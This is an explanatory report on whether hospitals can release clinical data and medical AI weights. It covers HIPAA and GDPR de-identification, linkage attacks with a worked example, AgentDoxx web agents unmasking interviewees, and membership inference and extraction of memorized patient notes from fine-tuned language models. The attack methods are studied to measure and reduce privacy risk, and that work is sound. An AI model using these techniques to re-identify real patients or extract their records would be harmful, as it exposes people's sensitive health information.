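# Releasing Clinical Data and Medical AI Models Under Privacy Constraints: Public Data as a Substitute for Patient Records

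## Clinical data, model weights and the choice of what to release

Medical AI models are trained on patient records, which hospitals can seldom publish because they describe real people. A model trained on these records may also reveal some of the information in them. Developers who want to share their work can limit who receives it, change the training so that the model exposes less, or train on other data instead. The loss in accuracy varies considerably with the kind of data and the task.

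NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has a family of language models, Lang1, that others might well want. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe training the models on 180 million of the hospital's notes, covering 11.7 million patients, and a large body of web text. After further training on five forecasting tasks, including which patients will return within 30 days and which claims the insurer will deny, a fairly small version beat a general-purpose model 70 times its size on all five. A large hospital could afford the main training run, which took about a month and some $180,000 of computing, but far fewer hospitals could supply the notes.

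A hospital in this position must decide whether to release the records, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), both or neither. NYU says the notes "cannot be made publicly available", but the decision about weights is harder.

### The three main kinds of clinical data

Free-text notes include the admission notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports that doctors and nurses write. According to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model can learn from them about treatment practices, documentation habits and the course of a patient's illness over time, which general text does not supply. The same detail makes notes hard to anonymize. A hospital can de-identify them by removing or altering names, dates and other identifiers, but the remaining story may still fit only one patient.

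Coded histories are dated lists of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. A model can process such a list much as it processes a sentence. EHRSHOT, a release from Stanford, includes a model trained to predict the next entry in the histories of 2.57 million de-identified patients. Since hospitals share many of the same codes, such a model may also work at other sites. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* tested this with a Stanford model, continuing its training on records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and from a Boston hospital.

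Medical images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans and digitised pathology slides, and collections can be huge. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, gathered 5.24 million three-dimensional scans from two decades of care at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They say public brain scans are scarce because a head scan also captures the patient's face.

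### From records to weights

Training usually has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pretrained their model, NYUTron, by hiding random words in 7.25 million NYU notes. The model predicted the missing words, and the training program adjusted its 109 million weights to improve later predictions. Kondepudi's group used a similar method for scans. Their model, NeuroVFM, is given a small part of a scan and predicts a compressed description of the rest.

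At the end of pretraining, the weights hold general patterns, but the model is not yet much use for any particular task. Lang1 forecast hospital outcomes no better than chance at this stage. The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to one task with a smaller set of labelled examples, such as discharge notes marked with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach the accuracy that the same kind of model, starting from random weights, reached with 100,000.

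Other hospitals want the weights because they can then skip the first stage, which requires millions of notes, and fine-tune on a modest local dataset.

Patient information can enter a model's weights during pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, the developers fine-tuned a language model on emergency department notes that still identified patients. They have not released the weights because someone might extract the original notes from them. A model pretrained on web text may therefore be unsafe to share if it was later fine-tuned on patient records.

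### Why the records and the weights are separate decisions

Publishing a dataset gives other people the records themselves. Published weights are numbers with no readable patient charts, but models memorize some of their training records, and a determined user may extract parts of them. A hospital can read through a dataset before release and remove what looks risky. It can't check weights by reading them, so the practical test is to attack the model and see what can be extracted.

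Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, argue that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, chiefly govern how people collect, access and disclose data, and offer little guidance on what a trained model may reveal. A hospital can therefore comply fully with the de-identification rules and still not know whether it may release a model's weights.

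What the hospital releases also affects how much control it keeps. If it hosts the model on its own servers and lets outsiders query it, it can limit and log their queries. If it posts the weights for download, users can probe them as often as they like, modify them and pass them on. When a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can drop that patient's record from the next version of a dataset, but removing the record's influence from a model already trained on it is hard, as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out.

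Holders of clinical data and models have made different choices about what to release. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and its partners cannot share the 585,657 pathology slides used to build the model in *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025), but anyone can download the model. *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026) also has open weights, while the scans remain under the licences and agreements of their original holders. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) limits access to its weights to researchers who hold the same data licences as its developers.

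Some of this variation makes sense, because training on tissue slides exposes a model to few patient names, while fine-tuning on identifiable notes exposes it to many. Some of it comes from uncertainty about how much patient information can be recovered from weights. In *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether weights trained on identifiable notes would be safe to release. They inserted invented names into the notes and could not recover much about patients with simple methods, but warned that more sophisticated ones might succeed. They released the weights so that other researchers could study the risk, but only to approved users who sign a data use agreement.

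A holder, or a developer without access to the records, has roughly these options:

- Open release: anyone may download the records or the weights.
- Credentialed access: only identified, trained users who sign a data use agreement receive them.
- Secure research environment: researchers analyse the records on a controlled computing system and take out only checked results.
- Differentially private training: the developer trains on the records under a mathematical limit, set by a number called epsilon, on how much any one record can change the model.
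- Public pretraining: the developer runs the first stage on data that others may use, and keeps patient records for fine-tuning or does without them.
- Relabelled or synthetic records: a shareable model learns from public records that a restricted model has labelled, or from artificial ones.

### What "public" means

Writers in this field use "public" to mean very different things. It can mean text and images that anyone can download. Lang1's web text came from such a collection, which contains 627 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, computer code and Wikipedia.

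"Public data" can also mean patient datasets that outsiders can obtain under certain conditions. The best known is MIMIC, a series of datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which are open to users who complete training and sign an agreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues call MIMIC-III "publicly available" directly after explaining that NYU's own notes are not. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between public, controlled-access and institutional data, and puts UK Biobank, the large British health study, in the controlled group.

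A smaller class of human data is open. *Open-fMIND* (2026) pools 322 sets of brain scans from research studies, with names and faces removed. Most of the sets carry a licence that waives nearly all restrictions.

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* reports that most published models of this type were trained on publicly available datasets, but this does not establish whose privacy was at stake. Public substitutes are data that others may use, used in place of restricted data, and they include both web text and MIMIC. A hospital that pretrains on web text keeps its patients' records out of that stage. If it pretrains on MIMIC, it also protects its own patients, but the model is still trained on the records of patients in Boston, and its weights may still need protection.

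### Measuring the gap

Most comparisons between restricted data and substitutes use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. In an invented example, a model estimates the risk that each of five patients will return to hospital. It gives risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two who later return, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three who do not. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not, and the model ranks five of them correctly, missing only the pair with risks of 0.4 and 0.7. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100, so a "point" is 0.01.

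AUROC does not reflect how rare the outcome is. In NYU's data for predicting deaths in hospital, fewer than 2% of admissions ended in death. A model could rank patients very well and still raise mostly false alarms.

The gap is the difference in a specified score, on the same test, between a model trained on restricted data and one trained on a substitute. It measures the performance lost by using the substitute only if the two models are otherwise the same, and often they aren't.

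Differences in architecture and training method make it hard to tell how much a model loses by learning from public data. Kondepudi's group tested every model on the same patients and trained the same kind of small classifier on top of each. Two models trained on public images trailed NeuroVFM by 2.24 and 2.88 points. Models trained on the same Michigan scans as NeuroVFM, but by other methods, trailed by 0.98 to 3.87 points. A change of method alone can therefore move the score as much as the gap that might be attributed to public data, and Kondepudi and colleagues say that the effects of data and method compound for the public-image models.

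Corpus size also matters. NeuroVFM gained 7 to 10 points as its share of the Michigan scans grew from 5% to 100%, so comparing a large private collection with a small public one mostly measures size. Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared Lang1 with Llama 3.2, a general model that also has one billion parameters but was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, against about 315 billion for Lang1. Lang1 still came out well ahead after the same fine-tuning, so the hospital's advantage there can't have come from the amount of text.

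NYUTron predicted readmission at NYU better than a model pretrained partly on University of Florida notes when both were fine-tuned on only 1,000 labelled examples, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. Reports of such a gap are therefore incomplete without the number of labelled examples.

The test-set condition is the easiest for researchers to break, because the hospital that supplied the training data usually also has test data to hand. The two sets then share a patient population, scanners, note templates and abbreviations. Some patients may even appear in both. About a third of those in the Michigan test had earlier scans in the training set, although removing them barely changed the results.

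Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, offer rare evidence of how large this home advantage might be. They pretrained a brain MRI model on scans from a large health system and compared it with three earlier models, including Michigan's NeuroVFM. On NYU Langone's patients, its average AUROC lead over every rival was at least 5.3%. At Massachusetts General Hospital, its smallest lead was 1.6%, and its lead over NeuroVFM in particular was much smaller than at NYU Langone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of learning from a single health system. The two hospitals' tests covered different diagnoses, which may account for part of the drop. They also fully fine-tuned every model except NeuroVFM, but they did this at both hospitals, so it can't easily explain why the lead shrank at one.

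Testing on a hospital's own data is the right way for that hospital to choose a model for its own wards. But such a test favors the hospital's own model, so a test at a third hospital is more useful to an outsider deciding whether to download the weights or whether a public substitute would do as well.

In an invented comparison that meets all these conditions, three copies of one architecture receive the same fine-tuning and are evaluated on the same test. The copy with no pretraining scores 0.60, the one pretrained on public data scores 0.76, and the one pretrained on hospital data scores 0.80. Public pretraining therefore recovers 80% of the gain from hospital pretraining (0.16 of 0.20), leaving a gap of 0.04.

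Both the gap and the share of the gain recovered are needed, because one can change while the other stays the same. If the three copies were given far more labelled examples, the score from the untrained start might rise to 0.74 while the other two scores stayed put. The gap would still be 0.04, but the substitute would recover only 0.02 of the 0.06 gain, or a third.

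## How patients are re-identified in released datasets

Before a US hospital publishes patient records, it normally de-identifies them under HIPAA. After that, HIPAA no longer restricts what anyone does with them. The US health department (HHS) says in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that the remaining risk of patients being identified is very small but "not zero". Most attacks compare a record without a name to data that includes names.

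### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

The current rule is in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations). It gives a hospital two routes. Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier, which the hospital must remove for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

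- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people share them
- all dates tied to the person except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers, including fingerprints and voiceprints
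- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

Sex, race, occupation, diagnoses, drugs and most ages may stay in the data. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. Under HHS's narrow reading, merely knowing about published re-identification methods does not count.

Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training judges whether an expected recipient could identify patients by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must find the risk "very small" and document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small." The released data can keep details that Safe Harbor removes, such as exact dates, if the expert finds that they add little risk.

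### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

The GDPR has no such checklist. If a European hospital replaces names with codes and stores the key separately, the records are pseudonymised, but the GDPR still treats them as personal data. It stops applying only when the data are anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A dataset that passes Safe Harbor can therefore still be personal data in Europe.

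Lawyers long disagreed about whether coded data are personal data in the hands of someone who lacks the key. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed this question in September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some of them, under codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could still identify the writers.

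A hospital can use this reasoning more easily when it sends coded records to one research group than when it posts them online, where it can't know what other information the downloaders have.

### A linkage attack step by step

In a linkage attack, someone matches the details left in a de-identified record to an outside source that includes names. In the classic case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used public records to find the governor of Massachusetts's medical records in a dataset without names. Her work influenced Safe Harbor's design. Full ZIP code, sex and date of birth are especially revealing together. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, cite two estimates of the share of Americans who have a unique combination of the three, 87% and 61%.

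In an invented example, a hospital releases the record of a 47-year-old woman from a three-digit ZIP area with 400,000 residents. The note says she broke her ankle in 2024 while driving a school bus. None of these details is on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove. An attacker looks for outside sources that overlap with the record and finds a 2024 local news story that names a 47-year-old driver who broke her ankle when her bus slid off an icy road. The attacker then has to check whether anyone else could fit the record.

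| Detail added | People who still fit | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the area | 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Woman | 204,000 | 1 in 204,000 |
| Aged 47 | 2,600 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Treated for a broken ankle in 2024 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Hurt while driving a school bus | 1 | certain |

The diagnosis does most of the narrowing here, and it is also the detail that researchers most want to keep.

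The last row depends on a count of everyone in the area, which attackers can rarely make. If a second driver of the same age had a similar accident that no newspaper covered, two people would fit the record, and the driver named in the story would have only a 50% chance of being the patient. A record can be unique in the released dataset, or in the attacker's list, without being unique in the population.

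If the hospital had known of the news story, the "actual knowledge" clause would have barred the release. But a hospital with 200,000 notes to publish can't check each one against the local press.

Weatherhead and colleagues used 133,262 artificial patients to measure how k, the number of people who fit a record, falls as details accumulate. They were studying doctors who describe a patient to a chatbot bit by bit, but the arithmetic is the same for a released record. Age by decade left a median group of about 13,700. The simulation then added sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, diagnoses and a drug, one at a time, and the median group was in single digits by the seventh or eighth detail. After at most 11 details, 79.9% of the sampled patients were in groups of fewer than five and 64.6% were unique. These percentages apply only to a population of about 133,000, and the same details would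 leave larger groups in a city of millions.

Some authorities set a minimum for k. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, does not publish counts from 1 to 10. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk limit of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, and *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) takes this limit as a model for release decisions. In its method, a hospital tries to re-identify its own patients before releasing their case summaries. A language model extracts clues from each summary and ranks the possible patients to produce a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three people, the hospital can redact more or withhold the summary.

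*PrivMeSA* (2026) uses a similar check for messages that one medical AI system sends to others. A language model gathers the patient's age, sex, vital signs and complaint from all the messages, and a program counts how many of 205,504 emergency patients match these details. The paper treats a count of ten or fewer as re-identification.

### What clinical notes still give away

Identifiers can appear anywhere in a note, so hospitals rely on software to find them, and the software misses some. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one model trained on a standard collection of notes found only 39% of the names in a different set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Current tools can score above 98% on a measure that combines missed identifiers with false alarms. But if a collection contains ten million identifiers and the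 software misses 1%, 100,000 remain. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* notes that the software also protects some demographic groups less well than others.

A hospital can hide the identifiers it misses by replacing those it finds with realistic invented ones, so readers can't tell which are real. This can keep human readers from spotting about 70% of the missed identifiers, according to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*. The text reads more naturally if the same invented name always stands for the same patient, but then a single missed real name can reveal that patient's identity everywhere the invented name appears.

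Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that even perfect de-identification software would not prevent re-identification. Safe Harbor removes only identifiers, such as a birth date, but a patient's identity also affects the medical facts in a note and incidental details such as a hobby. In their example, a note says that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, a form of competitive riding. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. Removing the medical facts as well would protect her better, but researchers would have little use for the note.

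They tested the argument on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, after a widely used program had removed the identifiers. They fine-tuned a small language model from 2018 to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, area income and insurance type, and the month and year of the note. For borough, the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 when the model read the original notes. When the model was given only the diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.59, somewhat better than guessing.

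To identify individuals, the researchers searched the hospital's patient database for everyone who matched the predictions and picked one person at random. At the attack's best setting, the pick was right for 0.34% of patients. An attacker who guessed the most common value for each fact was right for at most 0.0091%.

The language model therefore improved the odds about 37-fold, yet more than 99% of its picks were wrong, and the attacker could not have known which ones were right. Jiang and colleagues call their 0.34% figure conservative, because a real attacker could follow up the details in a note instead of picking at random, and could use a much stronger model. But they also gave their attacker the complete patient database and labelled notes to train on, which few outsiders would have, so a real attacker's success rate could be higher or lower. Part of the result also has little to do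 with failed de-identification, because the model predicted sex almost perfectly and Safe Harbor lets a note state the patient's sex.

AI agents that search the web can follow up details and help an attacker tell good matches from bad. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this on 822 artificial interviews about people's work. Each interview was based on a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. The five best set-ups named 47% to 48% of the subjects. The models also rated their own confidence, and in six set-ups 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names were correct. Three models named 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

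Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection, as at least one attacker could still identify 85.3% of a sample of the interviews that were identifiable before masking. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy, but in a clinical note that could mean falsifying the patient's history.

These results probably overstate the danger to a typical patient. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence online, and their interviews were not medical notes. They also attacked 1,250 real anonymised interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published, and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because nobody outside the company could check the other names. Patients who write about their illness online, or whose illness or accident made the news, are closer to the Reddit group than to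 the general population.

### Head scans, chest X-rays and voices

An image can identify a patient even after the hospital has deleted all the accompanying text. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, reconstructed faces from the head scans of 84 volunteers and used commercial software to compare them with photographs. The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 volunteers (83%). Choosing among 84 scans is much easier than searching a whole city. Researchers who share head scans now often remove the face from the image first.

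Chest X-rays can help re-identify patients even though they do not show faces. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, trained a model to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. Its AUROC was 0.994 on a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. An attacker would need a named X-ray, perhaps from a data breach or the patient's own files, and could then use it to find the patient's other images in a public dataset and read the attached diagnoses. Safe Harbor does not mention X-rays, although a strict reader could count them as biometric identifiers.

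*Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how the size of the search affects an attack. The researchers considered an attacker who collects named voice recordings from the web and compares them with unnamed recordings in a shared dataset. They first used interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities. In the main tests, only five people in the unnamed set were also among the attacker's named voices.

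When the attacker compared 163 unnamed voices with 1,000 named ones, the program correctly identified about two of the five people who were in both sets and made almost no false matches. As the number of comparisons grew, false matches became more common while correct ones stayed about level. The ratio of false to correct matches rose from 0.02 at about 100,000 comparisons to 1.41 at 6 million, where most matches were wrong. The voice software had already been trained on most of the celebrity recordings, which probably made the attack look stronger than it would be on new voices.

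Wiepert and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could match nameless recordings to named ones, using recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients, most of whom had speech disorders. Each test compared 55 nameless voices with 500 named ones. When all the recordings were of spoken sentences, there were 0.54 false matches for each correct one. When the nameless recordings were of a single held vowel, as in some speech examinations, there were 98.5 false matches for each correct one. But if the attacker also had named recordings of held vowels, that number fell to 0.39. Sharing only vowel recordings therefore protects patients until someone publishes named ones.

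Larger datasets are safer only if the attacker has just the audio. An attacker who also knows each speaker's sex can search among the men with a quarter of the comparisons, and knowing age or location would cut the number further.

### How often it happens outside experiments

Wiepert and colleagues also offer the best counterargument to these results, that few people who receive clinical data have any reason to re-identify patients. The risk to a patient is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Experiments measure only the chance of success. Contracts and monitored access can reduce the chance that someone tries.

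El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 published attacks on health and other data. Only two were on data that the holder had de-identified to existing standards. One of those two was on health records, and it re-identified 0.013% of patients. The best-known identifications outside such studies have come from people who wanted to prove a point or get a story, such as the New York Times reporters who traced a woman through search logs that AOL released in 2006.

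The small number of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, though. An insurer or blackmailer who identified a patient would have no reason to announce it, and HIPAA does not cover de-identified records after their release. The 2011 review also predates the language models that now do much of the searching. Some matches may not even need a motivated attacker. Wiepert and colleagues note that companies have collected billions of photographs from public websites so that customers can search for a face. A similar service for voices would include any medical recordings posted online, and a customer's search could then bring up a patient.

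The reply is therefore fairly convincing for coded tables shared with a known research group under contract, but much less so for detailed notes on the open web, which anyone can copy and attack again with each new generation of models.

### What de-identification costs a model

HHS accepts that de-identification loses information and may make the data less useful, but the effect on a model trained on the altered text can be too small to measure. In *Impact of De-Identification on Clinical Text Classification*, Obeid, Heider and colleagues (2019) trained several models to detect altered mental status, such as confusion, in 1,113 emergency department notes, and ran each model on the original notes and on de-identified copies. The best models were right about 95% of the time on both versions, and no model did significantly worse on the copies. The de-identification software had replaced only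 1,795 words, fewer than two per note, and a name or date gives little information about whether a patient is confused.

Models that forecast events could lose more, because Safe Harbor removes every date except the year. Two admissions three days apart then look the same as two admissions ten months apart. MIMIC's developers avoided this by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals. There may be no such compromise for voice recordings. Distorting a recording can hide the speaker's identity, but it also changes the fine qualities of sound that doctors use to diagnose neurological disease.

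Mistakes by de-identification software can do more damage than the rule itself, as when a program takes "Parkinson" for a surname and deletes a diagnosis. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared nine models on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group, which clinicians had marked up by hand. Microsoft's commercial service came close to the clinicians' accuracy, but the smaller general-purpose language models often removed too much or invented text.

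*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that language models can change clinically important facts while removing identifiers, and proposes a separate measure for such changes. The usual scores count the identifiers that a tool finds, misses or wrongly flags. A tool can score well and still insert a false statement into a patient's history, which a model trained on the notes would then learn from.

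## How model weights leak patient information

A hospital that releases only a trained model gives attackers no dataset to match against outside sources, but researchers have tried to extract patients' details from weights since at least 2021. They have recovered anything from almost nothing to long passages of patients' notes.

### Why a model retains individual records

If thousands of X-rays in a training set show ordinary pneumonia, removing any one of them would hardly change the model. But if only one patient in the dataset has a particular rare condition, the model can learn about it only from that patient, and the weights may fit that record very closely.

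The risk grows when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training records than on new ones. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2018 result that this gap limits how well an attacker can tell training patients from others. Small hospital cohorts are a particular worry because a model can fit a few records more closely than it can fit millions.

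Avoiding overfitting does not remove the problem. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) cites theoretical arguments that when a dataset contains many kinds of rare case, a model must fit the unusual records closely to do well on similar patients later. If so, accuracy comes with some loss of privacy, especially for rare diseases.

Models are also more likely to memorize repeated text. Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so the same history may appear in a dozen notes with small changes. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Software that removes only exact duplicates would therefore leave much of the risk.

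### What the attacker holds and learns

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A patient's record, or part of it | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Text extraction | A starting point, such as the opening of a note | Passages from the patient's notes |
| Disclosure of a diagnosis | Facts about the patient, such as a name and a visit date | A diagnosis, possibly in words that appear in no note |

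In membership inference, an attacker might submit a patient's chest X-ray to a diagnostic model to find out whether the model was trained on it. The model might return a 78% chance of pneumonia. Models tend to be slightly more confident on their training records, but 78% means little by itself because some X-rays are easy for any model. The attacker therefore uses reference models, which are similar models trained on similar data, to estimate how confident a model would be with and without this X-ray in its training data, and checks which estimate fits the 78% better.

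Researchers can turn this into a score for how exposed a single record is. They train many models, some with the record and some without, and note how much probability each gives to the correct answer. They convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The AUROC of the attack on that record is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example, both standard deviations are 0.3. For an unusual X-ray, models trained with it typically give the right diagnosis a probability of 90%, and models trained without it give 80%. The AUROC is 0.97. For an ordinary X-ray the probabilities might be 90% and 89.5%, and the AUROC is 0.55.

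An attacker who finds out that a patient's record was in the training data learns what the patients in that data have in common. If the model was trained on a hospital's whole population, the attacker learns that the patient was treated there. If it was a model trained only on cancer patients, such as one that predicts from blood tests how well immunotherapy will work, the attacker learns that the patient has cancer.

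Text extraction requires a model that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. An attacker can type the opening of a note and let the model continue it. Researchers often count a passage as memorized if 30 consecutive tokens match a training record, though standard phrases in hospital notes can also produce matches that long.

A model can also disclose a diagnosis without copying anything, for instance by listing a drug that mainly HIV patients take. Software that looks for matching text will miss this. Memorization is hard to tell from inference, since a good model may guess that an elderly heavy smoker has lung disease whether or not that patient was in the training data. The best check is to run the same attack on similar patients outside the training set.

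### Early attacks on BERT

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman et al., 2021) describes attacks on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, after it was trained on MIMIC-III notes containing invented names.

Researchers gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition, then ranked possible conditions by how well each fitted. With conditions taken from billing codes, the AUROC was 0.61. Ranking conditions by how common they were, ignoring the patient, would have scored 0.93. Putting the patient's name in every sentence before training raised the model's AUROC only to 0.62.

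Lehman and colleagues also trained a classifier on the numbers BERT produced when it processed a name and a condition together. Its AUROC was 0.92 with the name and 0.93 without it. The classifier had apparently learned which conditions were common but little about individual patients.

In one experiment, the researchers used a BERT trained on patient notes to generate 500,000 passages and picked out sentences that contained a patient's name. Of these, 23.5% also contained one of that patient's true conditions, compared with 12.2% for a BERT that had trained on no patient notes. They couldn't tell whether the difference came from memorized patients or from general knowledge of which conditions appear in these notes.

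These results are now mostly of historical interest. Only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's last name, so the model had few chances to link names to conditions. BERT is also poor at writing text, and it usually cannot write at all after fine-tuning, because developers replace the part that predicts words with one that outputs task labels, as *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains. Lehman and colleagues warned that text-generating models might memorize more, and advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

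### Copied notes from text-generating models

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3, a text-generating model with 8 billion parameters, to suggest diagnoses. They trained it on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained names and dates. Its top suggestion was then right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

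The researchers then gave the model the opening of each training record and let it continue. In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, which they checked against the original records. These included 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may be clinicians', since the paper's example is a doctor's signature on a report.

The model reproduced more when the attacker had more of the record. When the attacker supplied the first 50 tokens of a record, 2.3% of outputs contained a copied run of 30 tokens, compared with 28.2% when the attacker supplied the first 500. Before fine-tuning, the figure at 500 tokens was already 7.2%, which suggests that some matches were stock phrases.

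Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records. They found 128 sensitive details, including 30 that their identifier-detection software had missed, and concluded that automatic de-identification may not be enough. The 30 are weaker evidence for this than the other 98, because 23 of them were mentions of the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows. Most of the 98 were details such as drug or alcohol use, family circumstances, medical findings and medications, which de-identification software is not designed to remove.

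Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked would not have prevented this. When the researchers fine-tuned a medical version of Llama 3 on the same records, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes raised the share of outputs with copied text from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses less accurate.

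Later training on other data may not erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a model pretrained on medical guidelines and research papers, before and after fine-tuning it on exam questions. Of the guideline passages that at least one version reproduced, both reproduced 87% when prompted with 500-token openings and 62% to 72% when prompted with shorter ones. The guidelines were public, but if patient notes persist in the same way, a hospital can't rely on fine-tuning with public data to remove its notes from a model pretrained on them.

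### Diagnoses from an appointment reminder

Few outsiders have the first page of a patient's note. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi and colleagues instead asked what people around a patient could extract from a model. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a text-generating model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes that contained names and dates. The notes came from 26,948 patients at 192 small American family practices. Every patient had at least one of six conditions whose disclosure can cause harm: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or a past abortion.

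The researchers prompted the model to write a note about each patient, starting with public facts and then adding more. A second language model judged whether each note attributed the condition to the patient. Its judgments were unreliable when it had only symptoms, so a person rechecked those and overturned 82% of the ones on generated notes. The table gives the AUROC for patients in the training set.

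| What the attacker knows | Average of six conditions | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| These facts and the name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| These facts, the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician, practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
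| Appointment details, the reason and the clinician's account of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Leakage increases most when the prompt includes appointment details, which a relative or a billing clerk might see in a reminder email. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from the patient's records. Those notes drew on 2.8 different visits on average, even though the prompt gave the date of only one.

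To check whether the model was inferring the conditions or recalling them from training, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the attack on patients outside the training set, matched by age, sex and number of notes. With public facts alone, the results were the same for both groups. With the appointment details, the AUROC for training patients was higher by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The AUROC for patients outside the training set was therefore about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV, so most of the disclosure came from memorization.

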